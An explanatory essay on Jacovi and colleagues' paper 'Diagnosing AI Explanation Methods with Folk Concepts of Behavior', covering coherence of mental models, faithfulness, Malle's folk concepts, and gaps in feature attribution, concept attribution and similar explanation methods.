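# "Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior" by Alon Jacovi and co-authors

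## What problem does the paper address, and when does it call an explanation successful?

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022), Alon Jacovi, Jasmijn Bastings, Sebastian Gehrmann, Yoav Goldberg and Katja Filippova ask what people understand when they receive an explanation of something an AI system did. The paper belongs to explainable AI (XAI), which Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) define in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* as the field that develops and applies algorithms to explain the outputs of AI systems. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a component for explanations. The need is more pressing now because many of the most accurate models, including deep neural networks, are too complex for anyone to tell from inspecting them why they produced an output. Many XAI methods therefore use a second algorithm to probe the model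 after the fact. One common kind marks the words of a text, or the regions of an image, that most affected the output. Another looks for a small change to the input that would have reversed the output, such as an extra $200 of income on a loan application.

The person who receives an explanation, the *explainee*, forms a hypothesis about what led to the AI's behavior. Jacovi and colleagues call this hypothesis her *mental model*. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes the process by which the AI reached its output. A faithful explanation can still leave the explainee with a wrong mental model, which is the problem the paper addresses.

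Jacovi began the work during an internship at Google. Jacovi and Goldberg were at Bar Ilan University in Israel, and their three co-authors were at Google. The paper first appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 27 January 2022 and had reached its sixth version by November 2023. A single-page entry (p. 247) is in the proceedings of FAccT 2023, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency held in Chicago that June. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the full text in November 2023, in volume 78, pages 459–489, according to the bibliographic record. The header of the arXiv copy gives volume 73, apparently by mistake.

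### The complaint about mathematical properties

Researchers usually argue for an explanation method by showing that it has some formal property, such as accuracy, sufficiency (leaving out nothing crucial) or minimality (including nothing redundant). They define the property mathematically, then show that methods without it fail at something useful. Jacovi and colleagues grant that this approach is flexible, but object that the properties often come from practitioners' intuitions. Without some account of how people understand explanations, nobody can tell whether or why a given property helps to communicate anything. User studies could answer some of these questions, but researchers often release explanation tools to users they know nothing about.

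The habit has continued since the paper was published. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, using a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about each. Researchers proposed a new method in 77% of the papers, claimed to test faithfulness in 56%, and ran a user study in only 11%. These counts are rough, since the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of 25 spot checks, and the survey excluded human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common.

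Two of the five authors had already encountered the problem in a different context. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied systems that classify a text in two steps. A *selector* highlights some of the words, and a *predictor* receives only those words and picks the class. The highlight is a faithful explanation by the usual standard, since the predictor provably had no other input. It can still mislead, because the selector might compute an answer itself and encode it in the position of the highlight, at the start of the text for one class and at the end for another. The predictor can then recover the answer without using the words.

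Jacovi and Goldberg called this a Trojan explanation. To test whether real highlights carry such a signal, they trained a separate model to predict a system's decision from the pattern of the highlight alone, without the words. For one system, FRESH, on news articles, the model was right 35% of the time, against 25% by chance. This shows that nothing in the "faithful" design prevents the predictor from using the signal, though they noted that it doesn't prove the predictor does so.

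The paper's other main example involves no hidden code. A film review mentions the history of Iran and the reviewer's disappointment that the film is so short. Suppose the word "Iran" pushes the selector toward a negative verdict because of a correlation in its training data, while training on human-made highlights has led it to mark words like "disappointed". The selector passes on "disappointed", the predictor returns "negative", and the reader concludes that "disappointed" caused the verdict, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have flipped it.

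Jacovi and Goldberg traced such failures to a distinction from the social sciences between *causal attribution*, which assigns a chain of causes to a decision, and *social attribution*, the intent that an observer reads into that chain, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". Faithfulness concerns only the causes, but people infer an intent as well. Someone looking at a highlight may take it for a summary made before the decision, or for evidence picked out afterwards, when the system may be doing neither. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore called faithfulness alone a "vague and incomplete" requirement and proposed *aligned faithfulness*, which requires that the explanation describe the causes accurately and that the system behave in the way people will take the explanation to mean.

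In 2021, the definition of a good explanation still required faithfulness and added a second condition, but a year later the definition no longer included faithfulness.

### Success as coherence

Jacovi and colleagues start from what explanations do for people. Cognitive scientists often describe this as generalization and prediction, meaning that a person who understands one event knows what to expect of the next. So an explanation of an AI succeeds if it produces a *coherent* mental model, one that further observations of the AI's behavior don't contradict. They illustrate this with a ball hidden under a cup. Someone who believes the ball still exists lifts the cup, sees the ball, and has no reason to change her mind.

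Suppose a letter refusing a loan cites the applicant's short time in her job. She will probably conclude that she would have got the loan if she had been there longer. If a colleague with ten years in the job and an otherwise identical application is also refused, that contradicts her conclusion, and her mental model is incoherent. The rest of the paper uses four everyday categories of explanation to work out what the letter should have contained, and finds existing methods incomplete by that standard.

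This definition does not require an explanation to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues accept that faithfulness is therefore useful but not necessary, because it is one of several ways to bring about coherence. They argue that existing methods only approximate what the AI computes, and that an explanation probably can't be both completely faithful and readable. People also often accept explanations from each other without any guarantee that they are correct. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) has a similar idea of a mental model, which need only describe the behavior of interest, not the system's internals.

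Nobody can check every case, so coherence is tested within a *budget*, the amount of effort available for finding contradictions. If a "sufficient enough" search finds none, the explanation is "correct enough". In a footnote, Jacovi and colleagues leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is sufficient, and they list the question again under future work.

The size of the explainee's testing budget matters a good deal. As an example that is not in the paper, suppose a mental model gives the wrong prediction in 5% of cases, and the explainee tests it on cases drawn at random. The chance that all *n* tests come out right is 0.95ⁿ. For 20 tests that is about 36%, so the explainee would judge the flawed model coherent more than a third of the time. Bringing the chance below 5% takes 59 tests, or 299 if the model is wrong in only 1% of cases.

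Even this assumes that the tests resemble the cases that matter. If all the errors affect one small group of people and the tests leave that group out, more tests of the same kind will not find them. The same explanation can also succeed under a small budget and fail under a larger one, so a claim of success means little unless the budget is stated.

An explainee who finds a contradiction can adjust her mental model to remove it, then look at more cases and adjust again. Jacovi and colleagues call this process explanation, and conclude that ideal explanation is interactive. But the explainee revised her model to fit the earlier cases, so those cases are now only a weak test of it. In the arithmetic above, the count would go back to zero after every revision.

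In an appendix, Jacovi and colleagues argue that several existing measures can, with some reservations, be treated as measures of coherence. One is *fidelity*, which applies when the explanation is itself a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that stands in for the complicated one. Fidelity measures how well the simple model reproduces the complicated model's outputs. The simple model is the hypothesis, and every disagreement between the two models is a contradiction. The budget is the breadth and depth of the search for disagreements.

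But it is hard to say how much fidelity is enough for a person, and some of these simple models imitate the AI only near a single input. Another weakness follows from the paper's starting point. A fidelity score compares the simple model with the AI, so it measures the explainee's understanding only if she absorbs the simple model exactly as it is, and it is uncertain whether people do that.

To measure *simulatability*, researchers ask participants to predict what the AI will do. A wrong prediction is a clear sign of a contradiction somewhere in the participant's mental model. The test covers only final decisions, so it may not show where the contradiction lies, and someone who predicts the right output for the wrong reason will pass. Some researchers get closer to checking explanations against the truth by planting a watermark in the data that perfectly predicts the label, so that they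 know what the model must be relying on. The result is then informative only for examples with the watermark.

### Coherent and still false

One objection is that a mental model can fit every tested case and still be false. The reader of the film review believes that "disappointed" produced the negative verdict. If every review she checks contains both "disappointed" and "Iran", or neither, the verdicts will keep matching her belief even if "Iran" is the actual cause.

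Jacovi and colleagues can answer part of this. They want explainees to test the AI on altered cases, and swapping "Iran" for "Hawaii" exposes the error. A thorough enough search will expose any false mental model that fails somewhere. But explainees may still keep one that fails only in cases nobody checks, or in circumstances that have not come up yet.

The remainder may be tolerable for someone who only wants to predict the AI, but not for other purposes. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, partly to discourage discrimination. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that without faithful explanations a lender could name an innocuous reason when the actual basis was a protected characteristic. If the two usually go together among applicants, the innocuous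 reason will predict refusals quite well. An applicant who believed it could have a coherent mental model for years without ever learning the real reason, which the law entitles her to know. Jacovi and colleagues set aside the justification of decisions as a separate subject, but that doesn't exclude this case, because the law requires lenders to state what the decision was based on.

In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Martens and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor follows flawed AI advice because the explanation fits the doctor's mental model, even though the AI itself does not.

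Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022), in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, would not call any of these a success. Writing about language models, they agree with Jacovi and colleagues that people fill the gaps in an explanation from their own understanding of the world and can reach wrong conclusions as a result. But they require high fidelity, as well as completeness and attention to the user's mental model. They worry most about "untruthful rationalization", which can occur when a trusting user adjusts her mental model to a low-fidelity explanation. They consider it less severe when a skeptical user learns nothing. They also cite experiments in which even random heatmaps increased people's trust in a model's predictions.

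The two papers are not a direct exchange, since Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite only an earlier paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Still, the arguments of Jacovi and colleagues suggest a reply. There is no ground truth against which to prove an explanation correct, so nobody could show that they had met the demand. Sevastjanova and El-Assady partly concede this. They call an explanation's effect uncertain when its fidelity is unknown, and they suspect that complete explanations are sometimes impossible.

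This reply justifies accepting indirect evidence when nobody can prove an explanation correct, and coherence is decent indirect evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring whether the explanation is correct. Jacovi and colleagues seem to partly agree, since they write that an explanation should not describe the history of an event incorrectly and that the allowance they make is for uncertainty. On this reading, the disagreement is only about how much evidence to require. Their stronger claim, that faithfulness is not a necessary condition, is hard to defend when the explainee wants more than predictions.

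Demanding fidelity also raises a problem because the tests for it can conflict. Two standard tests for highlights are *sufficiency* (the model's score holds up when only the highlighted words are kept) and *comprehensiveness* (the score falls when those words are deleted). If a review contains both "great" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for a positive verdict, highlighting only "great" passes the first test and fails the second.

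Shanklin and colleagues proved that these two tests, and a third for numerical importance scores, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that each test corresponds to a different reading of what the explanation claims about the model, so one has to settle the claim before asking whether it is accurate. They cite Jacovi and Goldberg's phrase "vague and incomplete" as a close precedent. This gives some support for putting the explainee first, since a highlight alone doesn't make clear what is being claimed about the model.

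Other work tries to find a middle position between the two. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks when the distortions in an explanation belong to a successful idealization and when they deceive, and finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations are subject to idealization failure. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) counts an explanation as robust only if different methods with the same goal yield the same explanation. This test needs no ground truth. It could catch an artifact of one method, which a short search for contradictions might miss, but not an error that all the methods share.

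### Whether researchers now agree on what a good explanation is

Researchers don't agree on what makes an explanation successful. Moshkovitz and colleagues see no consensus even on what counts as an explanation, and 44% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) also starts from a lack of consensus about what makes an explanation good or useful. Its framework, designed with clinical tasks in mind, has four criteria: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Martens and colleagues call the problem ill-defined because the answer depends on the recipient, the goal and the circumstances.

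Much of this recent work comes close to Jacovi and colleagues in holding that the quality of an explanation depends on the person who receives it. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model well. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) divides explaining into two stages, each with its own criteria. The first produces factual information about the model, and in the second a person interprets that information.

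Other researchers have been much less receptive to dropping correctness from the definition. Martens and colleagues list both unfaithful and incoherent explanations among the causes of harm. By incoherent, they mean unclear, inconsistent, or at odds with the user's beliefs for no apparent reason. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that faithfulness is rarely sufficient but typically necessary. The narrow exception they mention is a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

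## What does the paper say people need to be told about an AI's behavior?

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, the explainee's mental model is a story about an *actor*, who has some picture of the world and acts on it. Jacovi and colleagues divide the story into four parts. They call these *folk concepts of behavior*, because people already use them to explain each other. The first version of the paper illustrates most of them with a bank robber:

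- The *internal representation* is how the actor represents the world. The man robbed the bank because he needed money.
- A *representation cause* is something in the world that affected this representation. He needed the money to treat an illness.
- An *external cause* affected the outcome without affecting the representation. The bank's alarm was faulty.
- A *contrast case* is the alternative event, real or imagined, against which someone explains what happened.

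A factor is a representation cause if changing it would have changed how the actor represented the world, and an external cause if changing it would have changed only the outcome.

### The car crash

The paper's main example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera made the car misread a 20 km/h speed sign as 50 km/h, so it drove at 50. It then hit a bump it could not observe, veered off the road and could no longer steer.

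| Part of the story | If it had been different | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 km/h sign, the camera, the debris on the camera | The car would have represented the sign differently | Representation causes |
| The car's reading of the sign as 50 km/h | The car would not have driven at 50 km/h because of the sign | Internal representation |
| The hidden bump | The car would still have misread the sign and driven at 50 km/h, but would not have crashed | External cause |
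| The crash into the wall | | The event to explain |

The debris is a representation cause even though the car never represented the debris itself. The bump is an external cause only because the car could not observe it. If a sensor had detected the bump in time, it would have become part of the car's representation of the road.

People need contrast cases because nobody can take in the whole causal history of an event. They shorten the history by comparing the event with a similar one and leaving out whatever would explain both. A *counterfactual* contrast is an event that did not happen. For example, the car would not have misidentified the sign if its camera had been clean. A *bifactual* contrast is a real event, such as the car's drive along the same road last week, when it had a clean camera, went 20 km/h, and did not crash.

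Jacovi and colleagues treat these as two ways of giving the same information about the debris. That is true only if nothing else relevant changed during the week. If the bump is new, we can't tell from last week's drive whether the debris or the bump made the difference. The counterfactual avoids this problem by holding everything else fixed, but nobody has observed it.

The test for causes is also less clear when one factor has two effects. Heavy rain, which is not in the paper's example, could blur the camera and make the road slippery. An external cause must have no effect on the representation, so rain would count as a representation cause, and someone who classified it that way might forget to mention the slippery road. It seems better to apply the test to each effect separately.

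The four concepts also help identify what the bank left out when it refused a loan and cited the applicant's short time in her job. The bank gave her a representation cause. It did not tell her how the system represented this fact, perhaps as a sign of unstable income, or how many years would have been enough. An external cause might also have played a part, such as a monthly cap on new loans that the bank applied after the system had scored her. Such a cap would explain why the bank also refused her colleague with ten years in the job.

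Jacovi and colleagues give robotics as an example of where external causes matter, since water damage or wear can change what a robot does. Methods that explain only the AI component leave out these causes.

### What the paper took from Malle

The categories come from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who argues in *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005) that people first judge whether a behavior was intentional. If they decide it wasn't, they explain it by naming a cause, as when Anne yawns because she slept badly. In one of his studies, people judged how intentional each of 20 behaviors was, and their judgments predicted almost perfectly (a correlation of at least 0.90) whether others would explain the behavior with causes or with reasons.

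According to Malle, people have three ways to explain an intentional action. They can give the person's *reasons*, which are the beliefs, desires and likings she considered when deciding to act, as in "she rushed off because she thought she was late for class". They can give the *causal history* of those reasons, which she need not have considered. For example, Anne invited Ben to dinner because she is friendly, but she did not think "I am friendly, so I should invite Ben". Or they can name *enabling factors*, which explain how an intended action succeeded, as in "she hit her free throws because she had practiced all week".

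Roughly, reasons became the internal representation, causal histories became representation causes, and enabling factors became external causes. Jacovi and colleagues say in a footnote that they simplified the terms slightly for readers in AI, but the changes are larger than that suggests.

Jacovi and co-authors dropped Malle's distinction between intentional and unintentional behavior. Nobody thinks the car meant to hit the wall, so Malle would treat the crash as unintentional and the debris, the misreading and the bump as plain causes of it. He would bring in reasons only when someone asked why the car was driving at 50.

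The bump doesn't fit Malle's enabling factors either. Malle (2000), in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, uses these only to answer the question "How was this possible?", as when Phoebe got all her work done because she drank a lot of coffee. The faulty alarm is an enabling factor because it helped the robber succeed, but the bump didn't help the car achieve any goal. "External cause" is a wider category that also covers whatever makes an action go wrong.

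Jacovi and colleagues also draw the line between reasons and their background differently from Malle. Under Malle's coding rules, something counts as a reason if the person had it in mind when she decided. "I interrupted her because I got a call on the other line" gives a reason, because the speaker was thinking about the call. Jacovi and colleagues classify the call as a representation cause, because it is an object in the world that affected the speaker's representation. Their version probably suits AI better. Engineers can clean a self-driving car's camera and run the car again, but it is much harder to establish what the car "had in mind".

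Jacovi and colleagues make little use of one part of Malle's theory that would have helped their argument. Malle holds that reasons have to make an action look reasonable, so an explainer can mention one reason and trust the audience to supply the others. For example, "She thought she was late" leaves out that she wanted to be on time, but everyone fills this in correctly. Jacovi and colleagues worry that people fill in an AI's missing reasons with the same confidence, though the AI may work nothing like a person.

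### Treating an AI as an actor

This assumes that the person receiving the explanation sees the AI as an actor with an internal representation. People often understand a non-human actor by imagining what they would have done in its place, which Jacovi and colleagues call *anthropomorphic bias*. They cite a 1944 experiment in which people attributed human-like behavior to simple moving shapes, and a recent study in which computer science students did something similar with AI.

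Other researchers in explainable AI make the same assumption. In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024) built a system that explains its predictions about what goal an agent, such as a player in a puzzle game, is pursuing. They based it on Malle's account of reasons because, they argue, people explain artificial agents with the concepts they use for humans and expect artificial agents to use those concepts too. They cite earlier work that Malle co-wrote to support this.

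Jacovi and colleagues consider the bias a danger to explanation and list three possible responses. Designers can *adapt* to it by finding out what kind of mind people perceive in the AI and building the AI to match. They can *control* it by steering people toward a more suitable perception. Or they can *remove* it by convincing people that the AI has no mind, much as a scientific explanation of how planes fly rules out a mind.

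Suppose a human driver would doubt a 50 km/h sign on a narrow street full of houses, and people expect the car to doubt it too. Engineers could adapt by making the car check each sign against a map. The manufacturer could control the perception that the car has doubts by telling owners that it follows whatever limit it reads, however odd. To remove the perception, the manufacturer would have to persuade owners that the sign reader is only pattern-matching software that doesn't think about streets.

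The four-part explanation controls anthropomorphic bias more than it removes it, since it gives the person receiving the explanation an internal representation to reason about. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this need not encourage excessive anthropomorphism. They leave removing the bias largely to future work, and note that how to convey that an AI lacks a mind is still an open question outside human-robot interaction.

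### From "intent" to "internal representation"

The first version of the paper, from January 2022, used much more mental language. In it, the car "believes" that the sign shows a limit of 50 km/h and "desires" to drive at 50. That version used "intentionality", or "intent" for short, for what was later called the internal representation, and "intent causes" for what became representation causes.

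Apart from sounding anthropomorphic, these words were confusing. Philosophers use "intentionality" for a mind's power to represent things, which is the sense Jacovi and colleagues meant. Malle uses the same word for whether someone acted on purpose, and "intent" in ordinary English also means purpose.

By the final version of November 2023, Jacovi and colleagues had replaced "intent" with "internal representation", and they avoided "beliefs" and "desires". Their discussion of anthropomorphic bias may explain the change. They added that present-day AI has no mind according to many philosophical definitions, and that philosophers dispute whether people can ever be correct in attributing mental states to it. The new term lets them describe what people attribute to an AI without taking a side in that dispute.

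Dropping the word "desire" removes a reminder to say what the actor was trying to achieve, though. Someone can now say how the AI represents something internally, such as reading a sign as 50 km/h, without mentioning a goal. Research on self-driving cars suggests that people would want to know the goal.

### How people explain self-driving cars

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, made short animated videos of 14 driving scenarios, seen from above. In one, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road from behind a truck. Each of 54 participants watched seven scenarios and answered four questions about the blue car: what it did, why it took those actions rather than others to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes to the scenario would make it act differently. The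 researchers called the vehicle a "self-driving car" for half of the participants and a "car" for the others.

A separate group of 382 people then rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. The researchers averaged the ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was into a single quality score.

The writers often mentioned purposes without being asked. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases like "in order to" or "to let". Explanations of the "self-driving car" referred to goals and intentions about as much as explanations of the "car", and received similar ratings. The best predictor of an explanation's quality was how much raters thought it addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. Answers to the questions about purpose and about influences scored slightly higher than the counterfactual answers (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10).

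These results support a weak form of the actor assumption. The most common phrase counted was "wait to", and people can say that a car waited for pedestrians to cross without believing it has a mind. Gyevnar and colleagues accept that people may not literally attribute mental states to machines and may only find it convenient to reason as if machines had them. That is enough for Jacovi and colleagues' argument, because someone who reasons this way will fill the gaps in an explanation just as someone who believes the machine has mental states would.

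The comparison between human and machine drivers is less informative than it looks, because the writers in the "car" group had to infer a human driver for themselves and the raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car. The comparison is therefore about how the writers phrased their answers. Cars in traffic also visibly behave like agents when they give way or overtake. People may be less inclined to see an agent in a system that scores loan applications, which shows no such behavior.

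The low ratings for counterfactuals conflict less than they seem to with a theory that requires contrast cases, because the question about purpose also contained a contrast. It asked why the car took these actions "over different actions". The raters were less keen on answers that change the circumstances until the car behaves differently. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a car that stops for pedestrians. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" identifies what set off the behavior. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" also gives the reason for it. Both are counterfactual contrasts, so the experiment is better evidence about which contrast to choose than about whether to include one. The clean camera in the crash example is the kind of contrast the raters liked less.

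Ratings of quality also don't measure coherence. Nobody in the experiment had to predict what the car would do next, and the blue cars were animations, so no driving system's later behavior could contradict an explanation. A reader may be satisfied with "It stopped to keep the pedestrians safe" and still be wrong about when the car would fail to stop. Earlier experiments that Gyevnar and colleagues cite did test prediction, on much simpler systems, and found that counterfactual explanations helped people predict better than mechanistic ones did. In one of these experiments, about an algorithm that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, participants also found the counterfactuals more satisfying. For a complicated system, the explanations people like best may not be the ones that best help them predict it.

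### Whether the attributions have to be correct

Anyone who follows the paper's advice has to say what the AI represents internally, preferably in everyday words. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current ways of finding this out for large language models are "too fragile". Researchers look inside a model for a state that does what a belief, desire or intention does, and call it by that name if they find one.

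Researchers often look for beliefs with a *probe*, a small classifier that receives only the model's internal activity and learns to tell whether the statement the model is processing is true. If the probe does well, they infer that the model represents truth. But one such probe failed to generalize to sentences with a negation. A probe might also detect something that merely correlates with truth, such as whether experts widely believe the statement.

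Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing a claim and *accepting* it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer can accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, whatever she believes. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance can change with the practical stakes. Both can guide a model's outputs and occur across many topics, so finding a state with these features using a probe doesn't show which it is. Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with behavior and observe how it changes as they vary the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They don't reject research on model internals or the practice of attributing beliefs to language models.

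Jacovi and colleagues make a claim about what people attribute to an AI, so this is not a direct objection to them. In the final version, they leave it to philosophers whether such attributions can be correct, and rely on the evidence that people often make them. Their test of coherence doesn't require an answer either. Whether or not cars think, "the car thinks the limit is 50" succeeds if it leads someone to the right predictions.

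Still, the argument matters for their advice because believing and accepting lead to different behavior. If someone hears that a language model "believes" a drug is safe, she will expect the same answer in every conversation. But if the model only accepts the claim, it may answer differently when a user mentions that a patient's life is at stake, which contradicts her mental model. Jacovi and colleagues can leave the philosophical question open, but whoever writes the explanation still has to check that the chosen word leads people to expect what the AI does in other contexts.

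## What do existing explanation methods leave out, and what remedy does the paper propose?

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi and colleagues use the folk concepts to look for gaps in existing methods. They describe how a method works, then decide which of the folk concepts its output provides and which the explainee has to guess. They then construct an example in which she guesses wrong, and describe later behavior by the AI that would contradict her guess.

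Jacovi and colleagues' analysis is qualitative and uses a fictional explainee, so it can identify mistakes that people could make but can't measure how often they make them. It assumes that the explainee sees the AI as an actor, receives one explanation and cannot ask for more. It also sets faithfulness aside, because missing information can mislead her even when everything in the explanation is accurate.

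### Four families of methods

*Training data attribution* looks for the training examples that most influenced a decision. *Influence functions*, for example, estimate how much the AI's error on the current input would change if a given example had been absent from training. Suppose an image classifier labels a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is a training image of a tiger. The explainee might conclude that the classifier recognizes the cat family, or that it relies on striped fur. The classifier then labels a lion as a non-carnivore, and the explanation is the same tiger. Now the tiger seems to be a contrast, meant to explain why the tiger counts as a carnivore and the lion doesn't. The second decision is inconsistent with recognizing the cat family, but relying on stripes would fit both decisions. The tiger is a representation cause in both cases, but the explainee never finds out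 what the classifier learned from it.

Highlights and heatmaps come from *feature attribution*, which usually works by altering the input and observing what happens to the output. Suppose a classifier rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the method highlights "Mexican". The explainee learns that the word mattered, but not how the classifier represented it or which replacement would have changed the rating. She would naturally compare the review with "Best Indian I've ever had!" if she thinks the classifier represented the word as a country, or with "Best fish I've ever had!" if she thinks it represented the word as a kind of food. She may choose the wrong comparison, and then the classifier won't behave as she expected.

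In an appendix, Jacovi and colleagues argue that people take explanations of single decisions to describe general behavior, even if a highlight is meant to apply to only one review. They therefore think the usual division between "local" explanations of one decision and "global" explanations of a whole model may be misleading.

*Concept attribution* looks inside the model for concepts that people recognize. If the method attributes the cat's classification to "whiskers", the explainee will probably assume that the classifier detected the whiskers in the picture. But long blades of grass may have triggered the concept, in which case the classifier will react the same way to images with similar grass and no whiskers. According to the first version of the paper, the explainee's false assumption has nothing to do with faithfulness, since the explanation included no claim about what caused the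 concept.

Ordinary probes have a second gap, which is that they can detect information about whiskers even if the model never uses it to decide. *Amnesic probing*, which Jacovi and Goldberg helped to develop, and other causal methods address this by removing the concept from the model's internal activity and checking whether the decision changes. This gives the explainee a contrast case, the same decision with and without the concept. She still can't tell whether whiskers or grass produced the concept, because the researchers intervened after the model had processed the image, and removing the concept would have the same effect either way.

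*Written rationales* come from models that learn to imitate human explanations, such as "because it has whiskers" or "because it eats meat". Jacovi and colleagues group them with concept attribution because both describe how the model represents the input, and they expect the same errors from both, though the technology is very different. They add that natural language may strengthen anthropomorphic bias. The grouping seems too neat, because what a rationale leaves out depends more on its wording than on the method. "Because it has whiskers" could equally refer to something in the picture, and a model could write a rationale that includes a contrast.

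The table condenses the diagnoses:

| Method | What the explainee gets | What she has to guess | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | Contrast case | Representation cause, internal representation | She picks a similarity that made no difference |
| Influence functions | Representation cause, and arguably a contrast case | Internal representation | She credits stripes when the AI used something else |
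| Feature attribution | Representation cause; also a contrast case for images and speech | Internal representation; also the contrast case for text | She thinks a pronoun signals gender when the AI used it to identify a noun |
| Ordinary concept attribution | Internal representation | Representation cause, contrast case | She assumes "striped rather than plain" when the contrast is "striped rather than dotted" |
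| Causal probing | Internal representation, contrast case | Representation cause | She assumes whiskers when the cause was grass |
| Written rationales | Internal representation | Representation cause, contrast case | The same errors as for ordinary concept attribution |

Jacovi and colleagues list the contrast case for influence functions as explicit in their table, but in the text they write that influential examples "do not communicate the contrast case", which is why the explainee can understand the tiger in two ways. The calculation compares the classifier with the same classifier trained without the tiger, but the explainee sees only a picture of a tiger. Since the paper is about what people receive, the text seems right and the table wrong. A caption could supply the contrast by stating that training without the tiger would have changed the error on this image, though not necessarily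 the decision.

Feature attribution has a similar problem. Jacovi and colleagues treat the contrast case as explicit for images and speech, where a method can vary the input continuously, and as implicit for text. But someone looking at a heatmap doesn't see the altered images. In the paper's first version, they describe the contrast behind these methods as an average over many random changes to the input, which is hard to picture as an alternative event.

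Jacovi and colleagues leave external causes out of all their diagnoses because the methods they examine cover only the AI's own mechanism. This is reasonable when the event to explain is a label on an image, but less so when something outside the AI, such as a bank's monthly cap on loans, can still change the outcome. A method that filled every gap in the table could still mislead an applicant about why the bank refused the loan.

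### A complete story that people can question

Jacovi and colleagues attribute all these failures to missing information and recommend two remedies. First, a complete explanation should show what in the input, the training data or the algorithm caused the AI to represent something, how this representation affected the outcome, and how changing the cause would have changed both. If external causes also contributed, the explanation should label them as external and give contrast cases for them too. Second, the person receiving the explanation should be able to question the AI and test what she now believes.

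Their example is another short review, "Thanks for the great service." A classifier rates it positive, and the explanation highlights the final period, which makes little sense to the explainee. A fuller explanation is that the period led the classifier to represent the text as not ending in a negative emoticon. If the review had ended in ":/", the classifier would have rated it negative. The explainee tries ":)" at the end, and the rating stays positive, as she would expect. Then she puts ":/" at the beginning, and the rating becomes negative. If she had concluded that only the ending matters, she now has to revise her mental model.

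In this example, the story had all its parts but could still give her too narrow an idea of the classifier's behavior, a problem she found by asking further questions. Questioning therefore seems the more important of the two remedies, especially as the diagnosis does not cover faithfulness. An invented story with a cause, a representation and a contrast case would count as complete until someone compared it with what the AI does.

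For the Mexican restaurant, a complete explanation might be that "Mexican" led the classifier to represent the review as about a national cuisine, which it associates with praise, and that "fish" in its place would have made the verdict negative. The explainee can check this by replacing "Mexican" with "Indian", which should leave the verdict positive, and then with "fish", which should reverse it.

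Somebody still has to find out that the classifier represents "Mexican" as a national cuisine, and the paper doesn't explain how. In a footnote, Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that many neural networks have no symbolic internal representations, which makes it harder to say what a correct guess would be. There may be no short phrase that accurately describes what the network does with the word.

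Jacovi and colleagues also call for research on the people who receive explanations, because what someone guesses depends on what she already knows. Existing work mostly divides people by their expertise in AI or in the task. They suggest that cognitive and social differences might matter too.

Combining existing methods, with a highlight to supply the cause and a probe to supply the representation, does not guarantee that the highlighted pixels produced the concept. Sullivan considers a related proposal, using several imperfect methods so that each compensates for the others' weaknesses, and warns that multiple explanations can confuse and overload people. Such a combination may be useful only to engineers who audit a model.

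### When is it acceptable to leave something out?

Jacovi and colleagues ask for every *relevant* folk concept, but give little guidance on which ones are relevant. Sullivan doesn't discuss folk concepts, but offers a way to approach this question by comparing explanation methods with simplified models in science. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles never interact. This is false but harmless at low pressure and high temperature, where interactions barely affect the quantities in the law. A 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution falsely assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther, and so attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

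Sullivan's working hypothesis is that explanation methods aim to simplify as the gas law does, distorting or omitting only what makes no difference to the outcome. One way to test this is to remove every feature the explanation leaves out and see whether the decision stays the same. If the classifier receives only "Mexican" and no longer returns "positive", the highlight left out something that mattered, presumably "Best".

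This is close to the sufficiency test for highlights, and it can detect a missing cause but not a missing representation. Even if "Mexican" alone were enough for a positive verdict, the explainee would still not know whether to compare it with "Indian" or "fish".

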